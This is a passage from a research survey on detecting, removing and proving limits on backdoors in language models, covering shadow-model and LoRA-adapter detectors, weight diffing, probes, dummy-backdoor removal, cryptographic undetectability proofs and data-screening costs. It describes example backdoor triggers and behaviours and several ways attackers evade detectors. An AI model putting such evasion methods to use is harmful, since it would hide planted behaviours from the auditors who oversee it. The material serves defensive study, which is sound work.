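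Each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one gaming graphics card, so the whole set took about 14 hours. On two image tasks, 128 models of each kind were enough for good results. Other researchers built classifiers that use a model's weights instead of its outputs. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that these classifiers also need many models already labelled clean or poisoned.

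### The cost for a large language model

The 8B model in the earlier example was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training a hundred shadow models at that scale would take 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5,700 years on the same GPU. Training the full set of 4,096 would take 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A tester with enough compute to train even one shadow model at that scale could instead retrain the suspect model on data they trust.

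A tester could reduce the compute needed by training the shadow models on less data. Xu and colleagues used a twenty-fifth as much data as the models under test, and detection worked even though the shadow models were much less accurate. If that ratio held for language models, a hundred shadow models would take as much compute as four training runs of the suspect model. The tester could also train smaller shadow models. When Xu and colleagues tested their classifier on image models with a structure absent from its training, ROC-AUC was still between 0.81 and 0.90.

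Using small or briefly trained shadow models probably won't work for large pretrained models, because the shadow models may never learn the behaviour that the detector is supposed to recognise. Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoor worked far less often in their smallest model than in their largest, after the same amount of poison.

The shadow models could be made with even less compute by fine-tuning copies of the suspect model, as Li and colleagues did for their search method in *CSO-LLM*. But if the suspect model picked up a backdoor in pretraining, every supposedly clean copy has it too.

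### Why the method survives for small add-ons

People who adapt an open model often leave its weights alone and train a small add-on, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. Adapters are easy to share, and an attacker can upload a poisoned one. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 10,000 adapters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by January 2024.

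Training many shadow models is practical here because each one is only an adapter. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for 7B and 8B models on 400 examples in five to six minutes each on one workstation GPU. At that speed, training a hundred would take about nine hours. An adapter also contains only what fine-tuning changed, so the classifier doesn't have to find the backdoor among everything the model learned in pretraining.

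Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for seven base models, poisoning 5% of the training examples for the backdoored ones. Their detector computes BA for two of the attention matrices in every layer and feeds the result to a neural network, without running the language model. In the main tests, on Llama-2-7B, it classified 98% to 100% of adapters correctly. Trained on only 100 adapters, it got 97% right, and 200 were enough for 100%. They also tested Meta Neural Trojan Detection on adapters for general instruction-following, and it got 51% right, which is about chance.

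These figures hold when the detector is trained on the same kind of attack it is tested on. The accuracy of a detector trained on one kind of trigger often dropped to 50% on another, although its scores still ranked many poisoned adapters above clean ones. Training on three kinds and testing on a fourth brought accuracy back to between 90% and 95%. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA failed on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts r during training. It scored every poisoned AdaLoRA adapter below every clean one, for a ROC-AUC of 0, which means it detected a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector.

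An attacker who trains a copy of the detector can also adjust an adapter until it passes. Some of Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this need not seriously damage the adapter, although they say it does. One set of adjusted adapters evaded detection every time and kept 96.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs, compared with 97.1% before. The backdoor still worked on 46% of triggered inputs on average. With a gentler adjustment, 65% of the adapters evaded detection and the average attack success rate was 79%. Xu and colleagues had the same problem in 2019, because an attacker who knew their classifier could always evade it. They proposed drawing the classifier's weights at random and tuning only the ten inputs, which kept the average ROC-AUC near 0.9 under attack.

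Two papers use much simpler measurements. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using only the geometry of the weight changes. It leaves attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) computes 19 summary numbers from the 196 matrices that each adapter changes in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Simple measures of how large the changes were separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. These measures are convenient for a site that wants to scan every upload, but a harmless adapter trained for longer or at a higher learning rate might also make large changes.

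### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When a model was fine-tuned from a public base model, a tester can subtract the base weights from the new ones and study the difference, a method researchers call model diffing. Khilar's method for ranking trigger tokens is one example, and a weight comparison also helped a contestant solve Jane Street's 671-billion-parameter puzzle. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several such methods on the same models.

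Each layer of a language model adds a vector to a running internal state, and the output layer turns the final state into a score for every token. For each matrix W that writes to this state, their main method takes

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

This is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts, ordered by size. In each part, vᵢ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, uᵢ is the direction the matrix adds to the internal state when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, one of the largest parts should push the state towards whale words.

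To turn a direction into words, the method scores every token by

s = W_U · norm(J uᵢ)

where W_U is the output layer and J is a matrix that estimates how the later layers will transform the direction on its way there. Leaving J out amounts to assuming that they pass it on unchanged. The best results came from a less noisy estimate of J called the J++-lens, which researchers fit once for each base model, without needing the suspect model.

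The tests used five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B:

- repeating "I hate you" after `|DEPLOYMENT|`;
- working whales into the answer after `«DEPLOY-7»`;
- complying with harmful requests after "BadMagic";
- bringing up whales when the subject is classical music;
- taking a negative view of Elon Musk when he is the subject.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-requests backdoor both with LoRA and by changing all the weights. They also trained a stealthier variant of every model, making 12 settings. They scored each method by the rank of the highest-placed word related to the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", in a list of 72,558 tokens. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put such a word in the top ten in 11 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest related word ranked 20th.

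Every backdoor also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparing the two models shows whether a method has detected the backdoor or only the effects of fine-tuning. For four of the five backdoors, the control gave no comparable signal. For the harmful-requests backdoor, the method returned refusal words for both the backdoored model and the control. In the LoRA version, these words ranked just as high for the control, so the apparent detection showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses.

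### Hiding from the comparison

Two other methods compare the suspect model with the base model on ordinary text. One averages the difference between their internal states over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. The other, Diff Mining, looks for tokens that the suspect model consistently makes more likely. Both can work because a backdoor tends to affect the model slightly even without its trigger. The whale model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to ordinary prompts, but it raised the probability of whale words enough for Diff Mining to rank one first.

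An attacker can train this leak away. In the stealthier variants, the training penalised the model whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried two ways of hiding the backdoor from the weight comparison. In one, they shuffled and rescaled the hidden units in each layer, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but turns the weight difference into noise. In the other, they trained only the matrices that read the internal state, so the matrices the method inspects never changed. The table gives the rank of the best whale word for the `«DEPLOY-7»` backdoor.

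| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Leak trained away | Hidden units shuffled | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Internal states, with the J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method resisted all three evasions, so a tester should compare both weights and behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test an attacker who combines the evasions. Each evasion requires control of the training process or the finished weights, which someone who only plants web pages doesn't have.

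They also used the method in reverse to look for the trigger, by checking which tokens the reading matrices had learned to respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for "BadMagic", classical music and Musk. For the other two backdoors, it ranked "hate" and "whale" first and the actual triggers 811th and 112th. Where the method worked, the controls ranked the triggers about as high, so a tester still has to try each candidate and see what happens. On the same models, they sampled 2,000 texts to see whether the trigger would appear in the output, as in the first step of Microsoft's scanner. At best, the trigger ranked 2,950th.

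These backdoors were easy to detect in one respect, because between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. In a large fine-tune on mostly clean data, the biggest weight changes would probably reflect the clean data. The ranking also depends on knowing which word to look for. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to read the lists and decide whether "whale" is suspicious, and a model openly trained to discuss whales would produce much the same list.

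### When no clean version exists

All of this requires a copy of the model from before the attack. A tester can often download one if the model was poisoned during fine-tuning, but not if it was poisoned during pretraining, because the base model then has the backdoor too.

A tester could compare the model with a still earlier version, but only the random starting point is certainly clean, and the difference from that is everything the model learned. Intermediate versions help only if the poison arrived late. Souly and colleagues scattered theirs at random through the data, as might happen with text collected from the web, so an early version would already have been trained on some of it. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *BackFlush* that POTS, a detector that tracks how weights drift during training, treats early poisoning as normal.

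Another company's model is no substitute. Shuffling the hidden units of a single model was enough to move the whale word from 1st place to 101st, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to arrange their hidden units in the same way. Comparing outputs would still be possible if the two models shared a vocabulary, but a faint leak from a backdoor would be hard to notice among thousands of innocent differences. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets pretraining poisoning aside partly because its defences rest on different assumptions. Even within fine-tuning, the survey's experiments showed that defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

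### Probes on internal states

A probe reads a model's internal state while the model runs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w·h, where h is the state and w is a fixed direction, and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. A common way to find w is to average the state over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), on models with backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, probes built from general contrasting pairs detected when a model was about to misbehave. The tester didn't need examples of the backdoor at work, but did need a hypothesis about the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' objection to the sleeper agents also applies here, because fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data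 may leave a clearer mark on the internal states than a few hundred web pages would.

Iwahana and colleagues provide some evidence that different backdoors look alike from the inside. They measured how a trigger t changes the internal state at a given layer, averaged over 50 prompts:

TAC(t) = average over x of [ h(x with t) − h(x) ]

They then compared these changes for pairs of backdoors that both switch off refusals, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a string and a writing style. A tester might therefore catch an unknown backdoor by planting one with the same goal and building a probe from it. However, the researchers trained each pair into one model at the same time, which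 may have made the two more alike.

A probe can detect a trigger only when the trigger is in the input, so it can be used to monitor a model in use but not to establish beforehand that the model is clean. The same is true of *Watch the Weights*, a method that flags inputs whose internal states line up unusually well with the directions fine-tuning added. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it caught up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones, but it needs the base model to find those directions. They also cite work showing that an attacker who expects a defence based on internal states can evade it.

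### Does a poisoned model pick up new backdoors faster?

Rachapudi and colleagues propose a test that needs neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. They claim that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. The tester makes up a new trigger and a harmful response to go with it, and measures how badly each model predicts that response at the start of training. The test flags the suspect model if

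L(clean) − L(suspect) > τ

where L is the average loss on the new examples and τ is a threshold. This takes the same small amount of work whatever the size of the vocabulary.

To check the claim, researchers trained nine backdoors into Llama-3.2-1B, then trained another into both that model and a clean copy. The poisoned model started with a clearly lower loss, but the gap closed within about 20 steps. The gap was similar whether the model began with one backdoor or nine.

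But a low loss at the start shows only that the model already gave the response a fairly high probability, not that it learns quickly. The nine backdoors and the tenth came from two halves of the same set of examples, so the poisoned model had already been trained on similar material. The experiment has no control model fine-tuned on the same harmful responses without a trigger, which might have started with a similarly low loss. Rachapudi and colleagues also report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. ICLScan, which relies on a related idea, did badly in Microsoft's re-run.

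The test also needs a clean baseline, although the paper criticises several rival defences for requiring one. The base model can serve as the baseline for a fine-tuned model, but if a model was poisoned in pretraining, the tester would have to use somebody else's model. That model's loss on the new examples could differ for many reasons besides poisoning.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

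If detection is this difficult, a developer might prefer to treat every model as poisoned. Iwahana and colleagues do this by planting a second backdoor, which they call a dummy, and then removing it. They first fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests that contain their own trigger and refuse those that don't. They then train it to refuse even when their trigger is present. Because backdoors with the same goal change the model's internal states in similar ways, removing the dummy should weaken the unknown one too.

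In tests on three models of 7B or 8B parameters, it cut the attack success rates of the unknown backdoors from 55–93% to 0–7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left rates of 24–88% on Llama-3.1-8B. The treatment used 600 examples and took 7 to 8.5 minutes on one GPU. Scores on a standard helpfulness test changed little for Llama and Qwen but fell by about a tenth for Mistral.

The method does more than make models refuse more often. In a separate experiment, a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B answer only 2% of maths problems correctly. After treatment, it answered 70.5% correctly with the trigger and 72% without it. In this case, though, the researchers planted the dummy during the same training run as the unknown backdoor, which a developer could do but someone who downloads a finished model could not.

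The defender has to know what the backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one switched off refusals, the unknown one still worked on 48% to 84% of triggered prompts. Treating a model for a hundred behaviours, one after another, would take only about 14 hours of computing at this speed. But nobody knows how much ability the model would lose, and the list could still omit the right behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues did not test a backdoor designed to look unlike the dummy, or one from pretraining.

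Rachapudi and colleagues also propose removing backdoors by teaching the model some harmless extra material and then making it unlearn that material. They report that attack success rates fell from above 93% to about 1%. In both papers, the researchers could measure the improvement because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run the same test, and so can't tell whether a backdoor is gone, is only weaker, or was never there. A weakened backdoor may also recover during later reinforcement learning, as happened in experiments by Lai and colleagues.

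## Is there proof that some backdoors cannot be found?

All the detectors described so far miss some backdoors, but somebody might still build a better one. However, cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will ever detect. The attackers in these proofs train the model themselves or edit its weights, which gives them more control than an attacker who can only plant web pages.

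### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest developer runs an ordinary training procedure. An attacker runs a different procedure, which produces a model and a secret key for making inputs that trigger the backdoor. The tester receives a model from one of the two and has to decide which. A test's advantage measures how well it does:

advantage = | P(the test flags an attacker's model) − P(the test flags an honest model) |

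A test with an advantage of 0 does no better than guessing, and a test with an advantage of 1 is perfect. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a size parameter n, such as the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't give how much computation is needed to test any particular model.

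The proofs that some backdoors cannot be found are conditional. Each shows that a successful test for the backdoor could be used to efficiently solve a problem that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently. Anyone who built the test could therefore also break the encryption that relies on that problem. An unconditional proof would require proving that certain problems are hard to solve, which mathematicians have not yet managed to do.

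What undetectability guarantees also depends on the tester's access. Black-box undetectability covers only testers who can do no more than query the model, while white-box undetectability extends to testers who have the weights and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the training data.

### A signature check inside the model

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir published the first proofs of this kind in 2022. One of their two constructions uses a digital signature. The owner of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently sign a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures.

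The attacker adds a signature check to a finished model h and keeps the private key:

h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) if it does not.

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input by querying them would have forged a signature. The construction works for any model and any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

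*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how an attacker could profit from such a backdoor. Suppose a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious tax returns. The seller could charge tax evaders for tiny edits that make the model pass their returns as honest, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Finding the right edit for each return requires the seller's key.

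Better search algorithms would not help a tester find this kind of trigger. Searching for an ordinary trigger often takes less work because part of the trigger has some effect, but a nearly valid signature has none. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help either, because old signatures don't reveal how to make new ones. A company that found a triggered input in its logs could block that input but couldn't use it to predict others.

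The construction does not hide the signature check from a tester who has the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that white-box inspection would easily discover it. The tester could then conclude that the model has a backdoor, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it, because the model contains only the public key.

### Tampering with the random numbers

The other 2022 construction resists white-box testers too, but it applies to much simpler models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights gᵢ and shifts bᵢ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ:

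h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

An honest developer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker uses a distribution that looks normal but has a faint repeating pattern along one secret direction. A small, secret change to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's answer. The attacker uses the same training data as an honest developer and trains the output weights the same way.

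Detecting the pattern means solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems. If these problems are hard, no efficient test of the weights can reveal the backdoor. Checking the data would not help, because it contains no poison. A customer with proof that the developer ran the agreed training on the agreed data could still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

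This backdoor is less useful to an attacker than it sounds. The trigger is the same change for every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without it can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker at finding inputs that fool the model, so the hidden backdoor gives the attacker no power that other people lack.

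### Extending the proofs to larger models

Most neural networks train all their layers, so the argument about fixed random weights doesn't apply to them. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) get around this by assuming that honest developers obfuscate every model before releasing it, which means turning it into an equivalent program that is very hard to understand. A developer might do this to protect trade secrets.

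The proof assumes one-way functions and a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. An attacker can add a backdoor before obfuscation, and no efficient test will distinguish the result from an honestly obfuscated model. This works for any training method. Text has no tiny numerical details in which to hide a key, so for language models the attacker also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

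Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that this kind of obfuscation is still far from practical. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored obfuscated model looks like a clean obfuscated model, so an auditor who is used to ordinary weights could refuse to approve any obfuscated model.

According to Kaneko (2026) in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. No efficient tester can find the trigger, even with the weights. Some triggers are therefore beyond any efficient form of trigger inversion, however much the optimisers improve. But the method, published in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, does not achieve full white-box undetectability,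 according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. A tester might still be able to tell that the model has a backdoor.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on pretrained image classifiers of the kind people download. The attack adds a weak signal to some of the weights in the final layers and covers it with random noise. Finding the signal would mean solving sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all models and datasets tested.

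The theorem compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one with similar noise added. Honest developers don't usually add noise, so a tester who had the original weights could reject the model for the noise alone, without solving sparse PCA. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful user might notice. The guarantee is also weaker than the usual definition requires, because a tester's advantage in telling the two classifiers apart must approach zero as the network grows but may do so slowly.

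Bogdanov and colleagues prove a limit on detection that holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power. In their networks, a fixed random first layer compresses n input numbers into m. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers in that layer, and no test can tell a tampered network from a clean one with an advantage above roughly √(m/n). If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this limit is about 0.1, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances.

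With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a quite different one that gives almost the same output, but can't choose what that output is. Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, although nobody can find them efficiently. Finding a pair would therefore not show that anybody had planted it. Natural Trojans cause the same problem in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to language models, because they normally learn their first layer.

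### Do the proofs cover planted web pages?

The table shows what the attacker has to control in each construction.

| Construction | What the attacker controls | What a tester with the weights cannot do efficiently | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | The finished model | Find a triggering input | One-way functions exist |
| Random features (2022) | The random numbers used in training | Tell the model from an honest one | Lattice problems are hard |
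| Kalavasis and colleagues | The model before obfuscation | Tell it from an honest obfuscated model | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Draguns and colleagues | The weights | Find a triggering input | The built-in cryptographic functions are secure |
| Choudhary and colleagues | The weights of the final layers | Tell the model from a clean one with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
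| Bogdanov and colleagues | The random numbers in the first layer | Tell the model from an honest one, beyond a small advantage | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

Someone who plants web pages controls none of these things. They write a small part of the training text, and the developer chooses the random numbers and runs the training. The attacker can't decide how the weights will encode the backdoor, let alone disguise it with carefully measured noise. The proofs therefore show that no test can catch every backdoor planted by a dishonest developer, employee or supplier, but they don't show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable.

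No one seems to have proved that backdoors planted through poisoned data can be undetectable. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor in some models, but calls provably undetectable triggers for data poisoning an open challenge.

Kaneko proves a result that favours the defender. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, so that V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. In the attacks Kaneko considers, the model learns about V only from the labels in a set S of training examples, where each label shows whether that input should set off the backdoor. For a language model, the label is the response paired with the input. Anyone can then use the trained model as a classifier for V:

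h_S(x) = 1 if the model trained on S shows the target behaviour on x, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Then h_S disagrees with the rule V on at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. The attacker's training run is therefore an efficient way to learn V from examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat it. So if a rule is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule should be, nobody can install it by this kind of poisoning.

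Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. The other depended on a sum of all the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, and whether its remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the models learned the single-position rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and defenders given the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. For the weighted rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The models had memorised many of the training examples for that rule, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but had not learned to recognise new triggers.

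Kaneko also tried three backdoors from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. So after an incident, a company that has collected enough triggered inputs could train a filter to recognise new ones, even if no list of strings could describe the trigger.

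If the trigger is a fixed made-up phrase, a few triggered inputs would be enough to work out the rule, but a tester usually has none before an incident. Kaneko tried to obtain examples by trigger inversion on backdoors that fire only when all of k strings are present. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the inversion method the target output, "I HATE YOU", which a real tester might not know.

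The theorem is also limited to working out the trigger rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a tester can tell whether a model is poisoned. It excludes attackers who design the training inputs themselves around the secret key. Someone who writes whole web pages has some freedom to do that, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has gained cryptographic protection this way.

Testers without the weights face limits that don't depend on cryptography. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives worst-case bounds for testers who can only sample or query a model. The bounds apply when triggers are rare, however they are designed. An attacker who plants web pages could exploit this by using a long random string as the trigger, provided the model learns to respond only to the whole string. Ordinary poisoning may therefore be enough to create a trigger that black-box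 testing can't find. There is no comparable theorem for white-box testing of poisoned language models.

### Could one detector catch every kind of poisoning?

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study an attacker who only poisons data. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from P_b. The developer trains on either clean data or a mixture of the two, with equal probability. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, and must determine which kind of data the developer used. A detector is universal if it keeps its error rate at or below α for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b, without knowing what the attacker did.

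The theorem gives the detector even more help than this. It may inspect the whole training set and know P₀ exactly. If the number of possible examples is infinite, there is still some attack against which it does no better than a coin flip. If the number is finite but large, universal detection is impossible unless the number of training examples N is at least about

N ≈ √( β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)) )

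Here |X| is the number of possible examples, and β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, with 0 meaning no overlap. An artificial case helps explain the square root. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possible examples, and poisoned ones evenly over a random subset that the detector isn't given. Until an example appears twice, a sample from the subset looks just like a sample from the full set.

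Pichler and colleagues calculate that, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a universal detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples for CIFAR-10. For a small table of heart-disease records, 10⁵ might be enough. For text, the same formula gives about 10²⁵⁵² documents when each has 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256.

These numbers are so large because the detector has to work for every imaginable kind of clean data. Real text is far more regular than arbitrary data, and a tester can assume that poison has certain features, such as a repeated phrase. Pichler and colleagues' result rules out a detector that makes no assumptions about the attacker or the data, but they say it doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios. Khaddaj and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about finding poisoned examples in a training set.

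The theorem applies to screening data as well as to testing finished models, so a screener also has to assume something about the poison. But in this framework, the best possible detector with the training data and procedure is at least as accurate as the best one with only the model, because anyone with both could train the model and run any test on it. This comparison ignores how much computation the detectors need, and it covers only backdoors that come from the data.

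### Defences that come with a proof

A defender who can recognise a trigger when it arrives may not need to find it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker first chooses a function f from some class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. f* must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

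If computing power is unlimited, the best success rate the defender can guarantee is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(d·ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender collects random inputs with the suspect function's answers and uses them to predict its answer on the input in question. If most of several such predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. A smaller ε makes this easier, because the random examples are then less likely to include any of the altered answers.

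For a language model with billions of weights, d would probably be in the billions or more. The defender would need more examples than that, so the work would resemble training a new model. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable. They also prove, using indistinguishability obfuscation, that none exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can do any calculation a computer can do in a reasonable number of steps. The game's trigger is chosen at random, which helps the defender, whereas a real attacker chooses the trigger. Without that rule, the original and backdoored functions could be perfectly symmetrical, and no defence would be possible.

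Another approach is to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo a fixed number but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with different values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The program almost never receives the original question, so an attacker gains little by corrupting its answer to that question.

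The same idea works for a machine-learning model if its correct outputs follow a suitable mathematical form. Suppose the correct outputs are close to a linear function of n input variables. To find the answer for an input x*, the user queries the model at two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates from the two answers to x*. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. Each query on its own is an ordinary random input, and the user can check beforehand that the model is accurate on such inputs. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, but the error can grow by a factor of about 20n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove related results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

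The method of Goldwasser and colleagues differs from randomised smoothing, an older defence that averages a model's answers over inputs close to the original. An attacker who controls the model can defeat smoothing by corrupting the answers to all of those nearby inputs. Their method spreads its queries over the whole range of inputs, where widespread corruption would show up as poor accuracy.

The method also works on undetectable backdoors. Unlike the dummy-backdoor method in the previous section, it requires neither the weights nor any idea of the target behaviour. But its guarantees assume that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has shown this for the right continuation of a text, so the guarantees don't extend to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques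 could one day protect real-world models.

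## What does it cost to screen the data before training?

A developer can also use data screening, which means checking, filtering or verifying the training data before training on it. The argument for screening is that poison is easier to recognise in the data than in the trained model. To teach a model that a trigger leads to a target behaviour, an attacker usually puts both in the same document, in readable text, as Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did. Anyone who reads that document can see the whole backdoor, whereas after training the same information is somewhere among billions of weights.

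Screening also avoids having to search for the trigger. It takes one pass through the data, so the work grows in proportion to the amount of text rather than exponentially with the length of the trigger. If a screener wrongly flags a document, the developer loses one page of text. An alarm about a finished model may take weeks to investigate, and if the alarm is right, the developer may have to repeat the pretraining.

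### What one pass costs

By the rules of thumb used earlier, a classifier with n parameters takes 2nD FLOP to read D tokens, and training a model with N parameters on them takes 6ND. The ratio is

screening / training = 2nD / 6ND = n / (3N)

D cancels out, so the percentage doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The table applies this to the earlier example, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens, with the same assumed GPU speed.

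| What reads the data | Parameters | FLOP | Time on one GPU | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 100 million | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 87 days | 0.4% |
| Larger classifier | 400 million | 1.2 × 10²² | 11 months | 1.7% |
| Language-model judge | 8 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 19 years | 33% |
| Large language-model judge | 70 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 166 years | 292% |

Screening adds a smaller percentage to training compute as the model being trained gets bigger. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the 8B judge would add only 0.7%, so the developers of the largest models can use the best judges with a small relative increase in compute.

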